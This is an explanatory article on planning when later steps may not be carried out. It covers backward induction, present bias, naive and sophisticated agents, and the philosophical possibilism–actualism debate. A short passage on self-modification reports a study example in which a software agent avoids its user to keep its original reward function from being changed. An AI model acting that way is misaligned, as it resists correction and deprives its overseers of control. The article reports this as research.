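# Planning on the Assumption That One's Later Actions Will Be Optimal

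## Planning when later steps may not be carried out

In possibilist planning, an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, finds the best plan it could carry out and takes the first step, whether or not it would carry out the rest. For example, someone might pay for a year of language lessons because a year of lessons would do her good, without considering how many she will attend. Planning this way does no harm if the agent completes the plan, but an agent that doesn't can end up worse off than it would have with a more modest plan.

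The name comes from possibilism, the view in ethics that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action available to it over time. Economists study much the same behaviour in work on procrastination and self-control, and computer scientists see it in programs that assign a value to an action by assuming that the best available actions will follow.

### Decision trees and backward induction

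The usual picture of a choice over several steps is a decision tree, which starts at a single choice point with one branch for each option. Some branches end in an outcome, while others lead to a further choice point, often after the agent has learned something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens on his way home to Ithaca. He can order his crew to tie him to the mast, in which case the ship takes him home and he has no further choice. Or he can sail unrestrained and reach a second choice point, within earshot of the sirens, where he can sail on or stay on the island for good. Before he sets out, he would most like to hear the song and go home a free man, then to go home tied to the mast with some humiliation, and last to live on the island. He also predicts that the song will change what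 he wants, so that at the second choice point he would stay.

Backward induction is the standard way to solve such a tree. One starts at the last choice points, works out what the agent would choose there, and replaces each choice point with the outcome of that choice. One then moves back a step and repeats the process until the first choice. At the second choice point, Ulysses would stay on the island, so sailing unrestrained is worth no more to him now than life on the island, and he chooses to be tied to the mast. A possibilist Ulysses doesn't work out what he would choose later. He sails unrestrained because he could then reach Ithaca without humiliation.

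Game theorists use the same method when different parties choose at different points. In the example in *Backward Induction*, a firm decides whether to enter a market, knowing that the incumbent can then fight or accommodate. The incumbent gets 40 from fighting and 60 from accommodating, so it will accommodate. The entrant would then make 40 by entering and nothing by staying out, so it enters. An agent that expects its preferences to change is in much the same position as the entrant, with its later self in place of the incumbent. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, treat an agent's selves at different dates as players in a game of this kind. At the last date the agent has only one possible action. One date earlier it picks its best action with the last one fixed, a date before that it takes both later actions as fixed, and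 so on back to the start. A possibilist planner ignores the constraints that later actions place on earlier choices, and chooses the whole sequence as if it could settle every step now.

### How reliable an agent must be before starting is worth it

Suppose an agent can accept a task or decline it. Accepting and delivering is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting and then failing is worth 0. Let p be the follow-through probability, the chance that the agent delivers once it has accepted.

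The possibilist planner compares 10 with 6 and accepts. The comparison doesn't involve p, so the planner accepts whether p is 0.9 or 0.05. A planner that accounts for its own failures weights each outcome's value by its probability, so its expected value of accepting is 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p. It accepts only if 10p > 6, or p > 0.6.

In general, write S for the value of succeeding, D for the value of declining and F for the value of failing, with S above D and D above F. Accepting is better when pS + (1 − p)F > D, which rearranges to

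p > p* = (D − F)/(S − F).

When p is below p*, an agent that accepts anyway loses D − [pS + (1 − p)F], which equals (p* − p)(S − F). At p = 0.3, accepting is worth 3 and declining is worth 6, so the possibilist planner loses 3. At p = 0.55, it loses 0.5. Above p*, it loses nothing, because accepting is also the right choice for the other planner.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad stopping halfway is. If failing were worth −10, because a client had relied on the work, p* would rise to 0.8. If failing were worth 5, p* would fall to 0.2, and if failing were no worse than declining, the agent would have nothing to lose by trying. So possibilist planning goes wrong only where an abandoned plan is worse than one never begun. John Broome's version of Abraham's journey to sacrifice Isaac, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), is such a case. If Abraham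 turns back at the foot of the mountain, he saves his son, but he has already damaged the trust between them, and he would have done better to stay at home.

An agent also does not need an accurate estimate of p. It needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. One that puts its chances at 0.95 when they are really 0.7 is badly overconfident and still chooses correctly in the example, while one that guesses 0.65 when the truth is 0.55 makes a much smaller error of judgement and pays for it. (Plans of many steps, each of which can fail, ask for more reliability at every step.)

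### Why later steps fail

The remedy for a failure depends on its cause, which a single number for p leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) mentions imperfect character, ignorance, lack of dexterity and the inability to comprehend a future act as reasons an agent would not do what would be best. For planning, it helps to sort the causes into four kinds by what happens at the later choice point: changed preferences, slips in execution, forgetting, and alteration of the agent itself.

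When its preferences have changed, the agent is alert and competent at the later choice point but departs from the plan because it now ranks the options differently. Ulysses is the standard example. An agent that knew what it would want later would also know whether it was going to carry out the plan, so p would be close to 0 or 1. It could also act on that knowledge beforehand by removing the tempting option or making it less attractive. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device, and an example is the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast.

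An agent slips when it still wants to carry out the planned action but does something else. The later choice is then more like a chance event. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with a rule under which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power α times its expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it chooses the best action more reliably. At α = 1 it takes the better of two options 73% of the time if they differ by one unit of utility and 95% of the time if they differ by three, so slips are more likely when they lose less utility. Evans and his co-authors warn against treating every lapse this way. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, an observer who attributes the failures to noise may conclude that this person prefers smoking.

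An agent may also fail to carry out a plan because it forgets to. It still wants to follow the plan and is able to, so a reminder may be enough. A reminder does little for an agent that remembers the plan but no longer wants to follow it.

Finally, the agent may change between one step and the next, possibly because of its own first action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model in which every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy that will select the next action. (A policy is a rule that maps everything that has happened so far to an action.) The model covers both a program that rewrites its own code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. In a second version, the action changes the agent's utility function, its measure of how good an outcome is.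 The paper then defines a "realistic" prediction of the future, which follows whatever policy will be in charge at each step, and an "ignorant" prediction, which assumes that the present policy stays in charge throughout. An agent that plans on the ignorant prediction makes a version of the possibilist planner's assumption, since it chooses its first action as if that action could not affect which policy selects the next one. The paper concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the policy model to agents that are less than perfectly rational.

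An agent that expects its goals to change, and plans accordingly, may also have a reason to prevent the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which a software agent that takes account of its own later inconsistency avoids the user to preserve its original reward function (the rule that scores its results).

There is no sharp boundary between a change in an agent's preferences and a change in the agent herself, and the sirens' song could count as either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice notes that, in extreme cases, a person may be so fragmented by transformation that she has no lasting concerns that her choices could serve poorly.

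### Present bias, and three kinds of agent

Time-inconsistency means ranking the same future options differently at different times, with no new information. One of its several sources is the distortion of probabilities. Hu and Zhou describe a gambler who, for this reason, plans to leave the casino if she is losing and play on if she is winning, but does the reverse once she is there. Most work on procrastination concerns a simpler source, present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate burdens and rewards.

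In 1999 the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, gave an example that shows the pattern. Asked in February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 arrives, most people are inclined to put it off. The usual formula for this, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, restate, gives a utility felt now a weight of 1 and a utility x periods away a weight of βδˣ. The agent at time t therefore maximises

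Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …),

where u is the utility of a single period. The factor δ is ordinary impatience, which compounds with delay. The factor β applies once, to everything that is not now, and a β below 1 is the present bias. With δ = 1, the February comparison is 7β hours against 8β, and the early date wins whatever β is. On April 1 it is 7 against 8β, and the worker postpones if β is below 7/8. Some authors write the same bias as a multiplier b = 1/β on present cost.

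Ordinary impatience, which discounts each day of delay at the same rate, cannot plausibly explain even a 1% preference for today over tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that this rate would give a year's delay a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and nobody is that impatient. Psychologists often use a hyperbolic curve instead, with weights such as 1/(1 + kx). O'Donoghue and Rabin think the β form is closer to the underlying psychology, though they concede that little direct evidence compares the two.

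The formula specifies what an agent wants at each date, but not what it expects to do later. A naive agent wrongly expects to follow its present plan. A partially naive agent knows that it has a present bias but underestimates it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and plans around them. A resolute agent carries out an earlier plan because it adopted that plan, even when it would choose differently if it were deciding afresh.

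Suppose the earlier task worth 10 consists of an effort of 40 followed by a reward of 50, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. When the offer arrives, all effort and rewards are still in the future, so the bias multiplies the value of every option by 0.7. Accepting and delivering looks best, at 7 against 4.2 for declining. When the time comes to work, the effort is immediate but the reward is still in the future and counts for only 0.7 × 50 = 35. This is less than 40, so an agent choosing afresh does nothing. The naive agent accepts and ends with 0. The sophisticated agent foresees the lapse and declines, for 6. The resolute agent accepts, does the work and gets 10. (These totals leave out the bias, which is how O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to measure welfare, although economists have no agreed criterion.) The naive agent expects to deliver and so sees no use for a device that would make it do so, but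 the sophisticated agent would give up as much as 4 of the final 10 for one.

Evans and his co-authors write programs for naive and sophisticated agents that walk around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. Naive Alice takes the shortest way to a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and she stops for doughnuts. Sophisticated Beth has similar preferences but goes the long way round. The programs differ only in how they simulate later choices. Alice's keeps counting delay from the present, so the doughnuts never look close. Beth's resets the delay to zero, as it will be when she gets there. If there were no detour, Beth would foresee giving in and go straight to a nearer doughnut shop, unless she valued the café enough to walk past the doughnuts.

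### A false belief and a view about what one ought to do

A naive agent and a possibilist in ethics can take the same first step for different reasons. The naive agent accepts a task because it falsely believes that it will finish. The possibilist may know that she will not, as in the case of Professor Procrastinate, who would agree to review a student's paper and then never review it. She still holds that she ought to accept, regardless of how she would act later, because accepting is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists hold that how she would act later does affect whether she ought to accept, though they can agree with possibilists on every prediction about her conduct.

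One way to tell the two apart is to supply the true value of p. In the example, a naive agent that learned it would deliver with a probability of 0.3 would decline, since it wanted the best result all along and had only misjudged its chances. The possibilist's view of what the agent ought to do would not change. In Hu and Zhou's model, a naive agent observes what it did, expects to do the same next time, and plans again. In a problem of T periods, its behaviour matches the sophisticated agent's after at most T − 1 such rounds, because each round corrects at least one more step, working back from the end. The proof assumes that the agent believes what it observes. People often do not seem to, and O'Donoghue and Rabin mention those who predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow.

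Philosophers also use "naive" for a position between the economists' naive agent and the possibilist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Ulysses, the naive chooser treats every path through the decision tree as possible, so he sails unrestrained even though he knows what the sirens will do to him. He has no false belief to correct, but he ignores what he knows when he decides, and he need not hold any theory of obligation. Evidence that people overestimate their own follow-through is evidence against the economists' naive agent's forecast, but not against the possibilist's claim about obligation. That claim also gives nobody a reason to expect that the work will get done.

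## Whether an agent ought to plan on doing its best later

The dispute over possibilism in ethics began in 1968, when the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. He started from the distribution principle, which says that a person who ought to do both A and B ought to do A and ought to do B. He added a claim he thought every utilitarian had to accept, that a person ought to do an act if and only if it would produce a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to her. Suppose a teacher can do the most good on a warm day by opening the window and shutting the door. By the distribution principle, he ought to open the window and he ought to shut the door. By the utilitarian claim, each of these acts must then do more good than the other, which is impossible.

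The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the debate between possibilists and actualists to the replies. Lars Bergström answered that the teacher can do both things, so they are not alternatives. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal assigned each act a time, so that its only alternatives are what the agent could do at that moment. In 1972 Harold Zellner showed that assigning times does not remove the contradiction. In his example, Tom would do best to travel to campus and teach, and next best to lend his car to two people for a date. But if he travelled to campus, he would skip his class, which is the worst thing he could do. Travelling is part of the best course, so by the distribution principle Tom ought to travel. But travelling would lead to the worst result, so on the utilitarian claim it is not what he ought to do. Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to decide whether it matters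 that Tom would skip his class.

Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, uses a broken promise to raise the same question. Suppose she has promised to give her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday, but she procrastinates and arrives without it. If people are only obliged to do what they can do, she has no obligation on Wednesday to hand out the list. But on Tuesday night, when she could still have written it, she was obliged to hand it out the next day. So an obligation needs two dates, one for when it holds and one for the act it concerns.

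That raises the problem of how to judge future acts from the present. One simple rule compares each future act with the alternatives the agent would have at the time. Goldman's example is Jones, a faculty member who could go to the office and either vote for a language requirement that the college ought to adopt or encourage a student to seek the psychiatric help he needs. Voting for the requirement is better than voting against it, and encouraging the student is better than discouraging him. The rule therefore implies that Jones ought to do both at the same hour, which is impossible. Goldman rejected the rule and argued, agreeing with a character in Iris Murdoch's novel *The Bell*, that people should heed their moral limitations and sometimes choose a lesser act. Patricia Greenspan defended possibilism against her in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter proposed a different version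 of actualism in 1986.

### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from a second essay that Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith, wrote in 1978. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. There are three outcomes, from best to worst:

1. Procrastinate agrees and reviews the paper, and the student gets a first-rate job offer.
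2. She declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else, and a second-rate offer follows.
3. She agrees and does not review the paper, and the student gets no offer.

If Procrastinate agreed, she would be able to write the review, but she would freely choose not to. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree and actualists that she ought to decline. Stated exactly, the two views are:

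- **Possibilism:** at time t, an agent ought to do A at a later time t′ if and only if she can do A at t′ and A is part of the best set of acts that she can perform from t′ until the last time she can act.
- **Actualism:** at time t, an agent ought to do A at t′ if and only if she can do A at t′ and what would happen if she did A is better than what would happen if she did any alternative at t′.

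Both definitions concern what an agent ought to do given all the relevant facts, including any she does not know. The examples usually assume that she knows all of them.

The problem can arise without promises or long delays. A summary of the debate on PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, describes a man whose best option is to eat one cookie and whose second-best is to eat none. If he ate one, he would finish the bag and make himself ill, even if he had resolved beforehand to stop after one. Possibilists hold that he ought to start eating.

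Most writers assume there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do if she agreed, which amounts to setting her probability of following through at zero. Actualists do not need that assumption, since they could apply the threshold p* derived earlier if she had some chance of writing the review. *Probabilism* (2023) raises the difficulty that, if freedom requires an open future, there may be no truths yet about what anyone would freely do. The paper develops a view of obligation compatible with an open future.

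### Ability and options

Actualists can grant that Procrastinate is able to review the paper, and Goldman's two accounts of ability show why. Her 1976 paper defines what might be called step-by-step ability. An agent has it if she can take a first step now, would be able to take a second if she took the first, and so on up to the act in question. Goldman has this kind of ability to buy a Coke five minutes from now, because she can get up from her desk, and could then walk to the machine and put in a quarter. If she types for another minute first, someone else may buy the last can, and she would lose the ability.

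In 1978 Goldman proposed a stricter account, on which an agent is able now to do something later if and only if she would do it if she now wanted to. Procrastinate has the step-by-step ability to review the paper, but she lacks the stricter ability if she would not write the review no matter what she wanted or intended when she answered the student. Goldman came to think that moral principles should assess only what agents can do in the stricter sense, since agents could make no practical use of instructions to do more.

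Possibilists and actualists can agree that Procrastinate has one kind of ability and lacks the other, and still disagree about which of the acts she can perform count as options in working out what she ought to do. Possibilists count every course that she could follow step by step. Most actualists count only what she can now ensure, or something close to it. Jackson and Pargetter, however, are actualists who think step-by-step ability is morally relevant. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, state the disagreement more narrowly. Actualists claim that facts about what an agent would freely do can sometimes affect her obligations, and possibilists claim that they never can.

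### Three objections to possibilism

The best-known objection is that acting on a possibilist obligation can lead to the worst possible outcome. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, give a numerical example. Alice and her former partner once promised to attend each other's weddings, and he has now invited her to his. Attending and staying sober would be worth 20, declining and working on a paper 15, and attending and getting drunk −20. If she accepted, she would get drunk. With these values p* is 35/40, or 0.875, so an actualist who worked with chances would tell Alice to accept only if her chance of staying sober were higher than that. A possibilist holds that she ought to accept anyway. Cohen and Timmerman then suppose that she would also drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians, and the possibilist verdict stays the same.

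Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman, another possibilist, reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Alice's unconditional obligation is to accept and stay sober, and therefore to accept. Her conditional obligation, given that she would not stay sober, is to decline, because that is the best option left once accepting and staying sober is excluded. So possibilists can say that something has gone wrong if she accepts and gets drunk, and that declining would have been better.

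This helps only if Alice cannot combine her conditional obligation with the fact that she would get drunk and conclude that she ought, without qualification, to decline. If she could, she would have an obligation to accept and another to decline. Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, gives an example that supports the possibilists on this point. Katia is going to kill a police officer and take his gun, and his brother will then come after her. Given that the brother is coming, she needs the gun to defend herself. It would be absurd for her to conclude that she ought to kill the officer, because the brother will come only if she does. She may not take something as given while it is still up to her. But when Alice answers the invitation, her later drunkenness may not be up to her in the same way. If it isn't, she has conflicting obligations, and the distinction doesn't settle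 which she should follow.

The second objection concerns advice. If Procrastinate asked a friend whether to agree, and the friend knew that she would never write the review, it seems he ought to tell her to decline. Possibilists can accept this and still deny that she ought to decline. The friend, like anyone else, ought to do the best he can, and if nothing he says will get the paper reviewed, the best he can do is talk her out of agreeing. Fred Feldman, who defended possibilism in a 1986 book, accepts that such advice is false. He compares the adviser to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, one should not tell him to turn right. This is a reasonable account of how to steer another person, but it is less help to Procrastinate when she has to decide by herself, since she cannot guide her own choice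 with advice she believes is false.

Christopher Woodard's 2009 objection considers only the agent's own interests. It would be best for Smith to buy a plane ticket and take the flight, but she is afraid of flying and would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that her not boarding has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket. If it does, possibilists need to explain why an agent's later conduct matters in prudence but not in morality.

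Zimmerman denies any asymmetry. He argues that both cases depend on what the agent can control, and that Smith has the same control over buying and boarding whether she would lose only her money or also disappoint a friend, so she ought to buy the ticket either way. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it may leave possibilists with an implausible verdict about the ticket. They can again add a conditional obligation not to buy it. Intuitions about prudence are also mixed, and some philosophers defend resolute choice.

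### Whether bad character excuses an agent

Possibilists object in turn that actualism lets people off too easily. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) discusses an example in which Gabi has $500. If she still has it tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives with it, but she would buy a tablet instead, whatever she intends today. Knowing this, she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. Actualists have to say that buying it today is permissible, although buying it tomorrow would be wrong. Yet on both days she could give up a trivial good and, through a series of steps, save three lives.

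In their other example, which they adapt from Zimmerman, Tammy has caught a stray cat. She could let it go and never hurt an animal again, but if she let it go, she would catch it later and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. On an actualist view, Tammy's own vice makes it obligatory for her to torture the cat for five minutes. Timmerman and Swenson add that a person seems to deserve no blame for a permissible act if she does it for the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. Tammy could therefore escape blame too, provided she wanted only to avoid doing something worse.

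Actualists reply that ignoring how people would behave has worse results. Agreeing to review the paper is part of both the best and the worst course open to Procrastinate, and he would follow the worst. Timmerman and Swenson think that actualists can give a satisfactory account of blame, and that possibilism has a comparable problem. In their example, Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. The two evenings would be equally good if he gave his spare income to charity tomorrow, but he would do so only if he had read Singer, because an evening of games would reinforce his selfishness. Playing games and then donating is one of the best courses available to him, so possibilists have to permit the games, whereas actualists require him to read.

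Andy's case bears on planning because the reading is a way to improve his later choice. *On Moral Obligations and Our Chances of Fulfilling Them* (2020) defends the principle that certain acts are wrong if the agent has good reason to believe they will drastically lower her chance of meeting a later obligation, compared with at least one other act available to her. Other considerations can outweigh this. If Andy ought to donate tomorrow, the principle would count against spending the evening on games instead of reading.

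The same disagreement affects judgements about who has harmed or benefited whom. If we hold Procrastinate's later conduct fixed, declining seems to benefit the student, who would otherwise have had no job offer, but if we do not, declining seems to deprive the student of a better offer. *Actualism and Joint Harm* (Thieme 2025) argues that the leading accounts of harm and benefit hold such conduct fixed, and so face objections that a possibilist account avoids.

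### Obligations that cannot all be met

Another problem is that some versions of actualism generate incompatible obligations. Suppose the actualist definition applies to whole courses of action as well as to single acts. Agreeing and then reviewing the paper would turn out better than any other course, so Procrastinate ought to do that. But declining would turn out better than agreeing, so she also ought to decline, and she cannot do both.

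Goldman avoided this in 1976 by assessing acts in the order the agent would perform them. The assessment starts with the acts the agent can perform immediately and picks the one that would have the best sequel. It then considers only the acts that could follow that one, picks the best in the same way, and so on. In the full version of the Jones example, Jones would discourage the student from seeking help if she went to the office, so she ought to stay at home, prepare her lecture and write her notes. She has no obligation to vote for the language requirement, even though voting for it is part of the best course open to her, because she would have to go to the office first.

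Jackson and Pargetter accept that Procrastinate has incompatible obligations and explain them as answers to different questions. She ought to decline when the options are the replies she can give today, but she ought to agree and write the review when the options are longer courses of action that include writing it or not. They also point out that she can avoid breaking any obligation. She ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she agreed, so if she did agree and write it, she would have had no obligation to decline.

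They have to give up the distribution principle, since they hold that Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review but deny that she ought to agree. Portmore regards this as a serious loss, because people rely on such inferences all the time. If Isaac ought to write a check and then mail it, he ought to write it. If Ibrahim ought to bake a cake and cannot do so without turning on the oven, he ought to turn on the oven.

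It also matters which options one compares. Portmore adapts a case from Jacob Ross in which a woman is about to give a rival a glass of arsenic solution. She could give water instead. She could also give drain cleaner, bleach or ammonia, each of which would cause permanent injury but not death. If she did not give drain cleaner, she would give the arsenic. So if the only options are giving drain cleaner and not giving it, she ought to give it. The same reasoning implies that she ought to give bleach and that she ought to give ammonia, but she has only one glass to give. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that she ought to choose water from the full set of drinks. They would still need to explain why that set, rather than one of the narrower ones, should guide her.

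### Securitism

To develop his own view, Portmore first asks what an agent may treat as given. In one of his examples, Dr Singh has two drugs and a patient with a painful condition. Both drugs together would cure him, either one alone would kill him, and without either he would be in pain for the rest of his life. She intends to kill him by giving him only drug A. If we treat it as given that she will not give him drug B, she ought not to give him drug A. But she controls whether she gives him drug B just as much as whether she gives him drug A, and if she now formed the intention to give him both, she would cure him. Portmore concludes that when we judge one act, we should not treat as given another act that the agent controls to the same degree.

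The same test applies to acts at different times. Someone who will drink too much tonight no matter what he intends now ought to arrange a ride home. Portmore accepts this inference, which he takes from Jackson and Pargetter, because the person cannot now control whether he drinks too much. If a firm intention formed now would keep him sober, he could not use the prospect of getting drunk to justify what he does now.

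Securitism, which Portmore set out in a 2011 book, builds this test into the definition of an option. An agent can secure a course of action if some intention she could form now would lead her to carry it out. She ought to do whatever belongs to the best course she can secure. A securitist uses the follow-through probability the agent would have if she formed the best intention available to her, while a simple actualist uses the probability as it stands.

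Securitism does best with the case of Professor Malice. A journal invites him to review a book by someone he dislikes. Accepting and writing a fair review would be worth 100, declining would be worth 75, and accepting and writing an unfair review would be worth −100. He always does what he intends, but he is going to intend to write an unfair review. A simple actualist says he ought to decline. That seems too lenient, since he only has to intend to be fair. A securitist holds that he ought to accept, but that Procrastinate ought to decline if no intention of hers would get the paper reviewed.

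Portmore adds that an agent can secure a course of action, in the relevant sense, only through intentions he could form while his other attitudes remained permissible. Suppose a man can make sure at two o'clock that he eats a healthy meal at six only by acquiring the irrational belief that his life depends on it. He has no obligation to believe that, so at two o'clock he has no obligation to eat the healthy meal at six.

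Gabi's case is still a problem for securitism. By stipulation, nothing she can intend today would make her save the three lives tomorrow, so a securitist has to agree with the actualist that she may buy the tablet. Under securitism, then, a stubborn enough vice is still an excuse. Professor Malice lacks that excuse only because his bad conduct depends on what he intends now.

Ross identified another difficulty, which he called the nonratifiability problem. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate it with a variation on the wedding example. Suppose that if Alice declined the invitation, she would go home and play video games, for a value of 5, although once there she could decide to work on her paper, for a value of 15. Before she answers, the best course she can secure is to decline and play games, since accepting would lead to a value of −20. On a securitist view, she is therefore obligated now to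 play games later. Once she is home, she can secure an evening of work, so she ought to work. Her obligation to play games was certain to lapse before it was time to play, even if she did nothing wrong in between.

Ross designed his own version of securitism to avoid this, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that it does not. They also think the problem is worse than it looks. If Alice were fully rational and knew that she would have decisive reason not to play games when the time came, she could not now decide to play them, and she cannot be obligated to make a decision she is unable to make. (A related difficulty about intentions lies behind the toxin puzzle.) A securitist can answer that an agent should plan around a future she cannot secure, just as she plans around other people's conduct. The reversal also matters little to Alice's first step, since she ought to decline the invitation whether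 she then works or plays games.

### The hybrid view

Some philosophers have tried to keep both verdicts by allowing more than one kind of obligation. In 1979 Michael McKinsey proposed that an agent has a primary obligation to follow the best course open to her. If she will not do that, he held, she has a secondary obligation to follow the next best, and so on down to the course ranked just above the one she will actually take. On this view, Procrastinate's primary obligation is to agree and write the review, and her secondary obligation is to decline.

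Timmerman and Cohen's hybrid view, from 2016, has one moral obligation and a separate "ought" for deciding what to do. The obligation is the possibilist one. The practical "ought" tells the agent to fulfil that obligation if she can ensure now that she will, and otherwise to take the least bad course that she can ensure. The four views give these answers about the two professors:

| View | Procrastinate, if no present intention would get the paper reviewed | Malice, who would carry out an intention to be fair |
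|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Agree | Accept |
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept |
| Hybrid view | Obliged to agree, but practically ought to decline | Accept on both counts |

The hybrid view does best in high-stakes cases such as the wedding, where Alice would kill three pedestrians afterward if she attended. On this view, she does wrong by declining, because she could have kept her promise and stayed sober, and her bad habits do not cancel the obligation. But in practice she still ought to decline, and if she does, nobody gets hurt. A possibilist who appeals to conditional obligation says something close to this, but Cohen and Timmerman say explicitly that the practical "ought" is the one to act on.

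Tammy's case is harder for Cohen and Timmerman. If no intention she could form now would stop her from torturing the cat later, then torturing it for five minutes is the least bad course she can ensure, and she practically ought to do it. Unlike actualists, they can say that she acts wrongly in doing so. But they object to actualism and securitism partly because those views prescribe bad behaviour, and here their own guidance recommends the same act. The nonratifiability problem also seems to return. Alice's moral obligation never reverses, but before she declines the invitation, she practically ought to play games later, and once she is home, she practically ought to work.

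## Whether forming a plan can bind a later self

Securitism judges an agent by what her present intentions would lead her to do, but it doesn't explain why an intention formed today should make any difference tomorrow if by then she would rather do something else. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether having made a plan can give a rational agent a reason to carry it out, and about whether she could even form the plan, knowing that she will have no other reason to follow it.

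### One decision tree, solved three ways

Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes a version of the Sirens story in which nobody has yet thought of tying the sailor to the mast. The sailor can avoid the island and get home late, or he can go near it. If he goes near, he then chooses again, either sailing on and getting home early or staying and dying on the island. Suppose that when he sets out he values getting home early at 10, getting home late at 6 and dying on the island at 0. Once he hears the song, he will prefer to stay. Hammond studied the same pattern in 1976 using the example of a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but would no longer want to stop once he had tried it.

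A naive sailor goes near the island, expecting 10, but he stays there and ends with 0.

A sophisticated sailor foresees that he would stay, so he takes the detour for 6. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz called this strategy consistent planning. The agent chooses the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz's other strategy was precommitment, in which the agent binds himself to his original plan. In 1968 Robert Pollak clarified the contrast between sophisticated and naive agents.

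A resolute sailor goes near the island, hears the song and sails on because that was his plan. He gets 10. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

Hammond's recent paper also uses the story to make a point about options that an agent has not thought of. In his telling, earlier sailors pictured only a direct route and a detour, and they discovered the second choice point when they reached it. The sorceress Circe warns Ulysses about it, then suggests plugging the crew's ears with wax, and finally tying Ulysses to the mast with his own ears open. If the discomfort of the ropes lowers his payoff by 1, he can now get 9. A sophisticated sailor who had never thought of the ropes would reason correctly and still take the detour, which gives him 6.

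### The case for resolute choice

The resolute sailor does better than a sophisticated one, whether or not the sophisticated one uses ropes. The resolute sailor doesn't need a crew he can trust, and he can still change course if a storm comes.

His plan is also the same as the naive sailor's. Hu and Zhou define a pre-committed agent as one who can hold to the plan she makes at the outset. She finds that plan by solving the same problem a naive agent solves when first planning, and the two differ only in what they do afterwards. Possibilist planning is therefore the right method for an agent who will carry out her plans. The question is whether a rational agent could carry out her plans without ropes.

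Resolute choice suits some other agents better than it suits Ulysses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders usually have in mind agents whose attitudes do not change, but who violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an outcome that two options share should make no difference to the choice between them. The best-known violation is the Allais paradox. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to an option that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, they would rather have $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 than $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34.

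Suppose that someone with these preferences can choose after learning whether her ticket is among the first 34. Beforehand, she plans to try for the $2,500. If she then learns that her ticket is among them, she can have $2,400 for certain, and she may take it because it is certain. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and might pay a small fee to fix her choice in advance. A resolute agent would keep to the plan and save the fee. Her information has changed between the two dates but her tastes have not, so it is easier to see the plan as still her own.

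### Whether the later self has a reason to comply

The main objection to resolute choice is that an agent has no reason to follow her plan once she reaches the second choice point. It is hard to say what it would mean to choose against one's all-things-considered preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if an agent cares about honouring her commitments, the value of the outcomes should already include this concern. The sailor would then prefer to sail on, and a sophisticated chooser would predict this. A defender could instead say that the sailor is not free to choose at the second point, but then the decision tree is not an accurate model of his situation.

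Hammond's theory excludes resolute choice because it treats each choice point as the start of a new tree, where an agent's earlier intentions have no bearing on what she does. That assumption makes the theory simpler, but it can't serve as an argument against McClennen, because it is the claim he disputes.

McClennen looked for a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, replies that each party to a bargain must be able to respond to what the other does. The earlier self will not be around to respond if the later self breaks the agreement. In the sailor's case, the later self also gets nothing he wants from the bargain, because he would rather be on the island.

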